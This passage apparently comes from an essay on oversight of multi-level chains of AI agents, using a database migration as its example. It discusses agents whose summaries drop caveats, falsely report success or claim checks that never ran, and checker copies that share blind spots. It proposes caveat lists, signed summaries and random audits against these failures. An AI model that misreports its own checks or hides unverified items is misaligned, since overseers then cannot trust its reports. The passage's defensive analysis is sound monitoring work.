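| 40% | 60% | 22% | 8% |

If each of three levels drops 20% of caveats, a single caveat has about an even chance of reaching the chief executive. If the report starts with three caveats and each is dropped or kept independently, all three arrive only 13% of the time. For a single caveat to have a 95% chance of getting through all three levels, each level could drop no more than 1.7% of caveats.

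These drop rates are invented, and real rates will vary from caveat to caveat. Suppose every level keeps the harmless half of the caveats and drops 40% of the awkward half. The first level still drops 20% of all caveats, but only 22% of the awkward ones reach the top. The research on project managers suggests that losses may also increase near the top, where recipients have more power over the sender's career.

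Reports also become outdated as they pass up through several levels. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that his brigade commander's report was due on Friday, so the battalions wrote theirs on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday. The companies therefore had to describe events that hadn't happened yet, and part of the commander's Friday report was a two-day-old forecast written as fact.

Instructions also lose detail as they are passed down. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain of agents, each may carry out any request that doesn't break a clear rule, so a small misunderstanding near the top passes through every level unquestioned. They want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request is ambiguous in context.

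One remedy is for each level to copy the "unverified" list of caveats word for word. A level may add items, but it can remove one only by citing the check that resolved it. If the subagent lists five items and the coordinating agent resolves two, the engineer should receive three. A program can compare the lists and flag any item removed without a cited check. Reading the main points back to the sender, as the doctors in the I-PASS trial did, also catches omissions, but each readback covers only one handover.

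A list of caveats that only grows will eventually be too long to read. If 400 subagents each report three caveats, the chief executive will receive 1,200. Each level should therefore put the caveats that affect the next decision first and attach the rest in full.

### Several checkers with the same blind spot

Two checkers that each miss 20% of false reports together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but copies of one model may tend to miss the same reports.

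Suppose 10% of false reports contain an error that every copy misses, and each copy independently misses one in nine of the others. Each copy still misses 20% overall, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. For *n* copies, the share that all of them miss is:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ

| Number of checkers | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
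| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A second copy lowers the miss rate, but further copies barely change it. A principal that assumed the copies' errors were independent would believe three copies missed fewer than one false report in 100, when they missed one in ten.

The principal can use false reports it has already uncovered to measure how often both checkers miss the same ones. It gives 100 of these reports, with their records, to each checker separately. If each checker misses 20 and their errors are independent, both should miss about four of the same reports. If both miss the same 11, they share a blind spot, and the principal should replace one of them with a checker that uses different evidence. The test should exclude reports that these checkers originally uncovered, because including them would make both look better than they are.

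### Signed summaries

In a chain of signed summaries, each level states what it checked in the report from the level below and what it accepted on trust. For the migration, it could work like this:

1. The subagent sends its report, with evidence for each claim and a list of what it has not verified.
2. The coordinating agent checks some of the claims itself and writes a summary that lists each check, its time and its result.
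3. It attaches the subagent's original report and signs both.
4. The engineer does the same with the coordinating agent's summary and repeats at least one of its checks.

The operations manager then receives a table like this one, with invented entries.

| Claim | Subagent | Coordinating agent | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tables match | Compared at 2:15 | Compared again at 2:27 | Accepted on trust |
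| Customers can log in | Tested one account | Accepted on trust | Tested five accounts |
| Invoice totals agree | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

A summary such as "Migration complete, approved by three levels" would have left out the information in the last row. The table also keeps the engineer from counting the coordinating agent's trust in the subagent as a second test.

A signature can't prove that the signer did the check. Army rules required superiors to counsel their officers every quarter, and the officer, the superior and a more senior officer all had to sign for it. Wong and Gerras found that the quarterly sessions very rarely took place. People made up the dates, taking care to avoid weekends. The extra signatures added no assurance because everyone regarded signing as a formality.

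Wong and Gerras recommend keeping signatures for important matters and using sampling or audits for minor ones. Some requirements need neither, such as the Army's rule that officers attest they had started a feedback survey in the last three years, which a computer could easily have looked up. In a chain of agents, software can confirm that a comparison ran, so signatures are needed only for judgements such as whether one login test is enough.

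### What the top must sample for itself

Suppose the company has 400 branch databases to move. It assigns one subagent to each and has 20 coordinating agents supervise 20 subagents each. Each coordinating agent checks half of the reports it receives with a method that catches 80% of the false ones, so it misses 60% of all false reports. If the operations manager only reads the summaries, 60% still go undetected. If the manager's staff also check a random half of the databases with an equally good independent method, 36% go undetected.

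The manager may not need to check that many to find out whether the chain works. If 20 of the 400 databases have failed despite a report of success, a random sample of 55, which costs $5,500 to check at $100 each, has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding no failures in the sample would be good evidence that fewer than 5% of the reports are false, provided the checks are accurate. It would not show that every database is sound, and one bad switch could still cost $20,000.

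The manager's staff should choose the databases themselves, including some from each coordinating agent, and read them directly. When they find a failure, they should look up what the coordinating agent signed. An agent that accepted the report on trust and said so gave an honest summary. If the agent claimed to have compared the tables but the log contains no comparison, the staff should check every other summary it signed. If the agent ran the comparison and missed the fault, the method needs fixing, and other coordinating agents that use it may have missed the same fault.

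Where people supervise the subagents, the manager should announce the sampling in advance and say that it covers everyone, to avoid the distrust that the state government audits produced. The manager also has to accept accurate bad news. Wong and Gerras advise leaders to aim for full compliance but be satisfied when some reports show 85%. A supervisor who reports 17 of 20 databases moved has told the manager which three still need work. If that supervisor fares worse than one who falsely reported 20, he or she will probably report 20 next time too.
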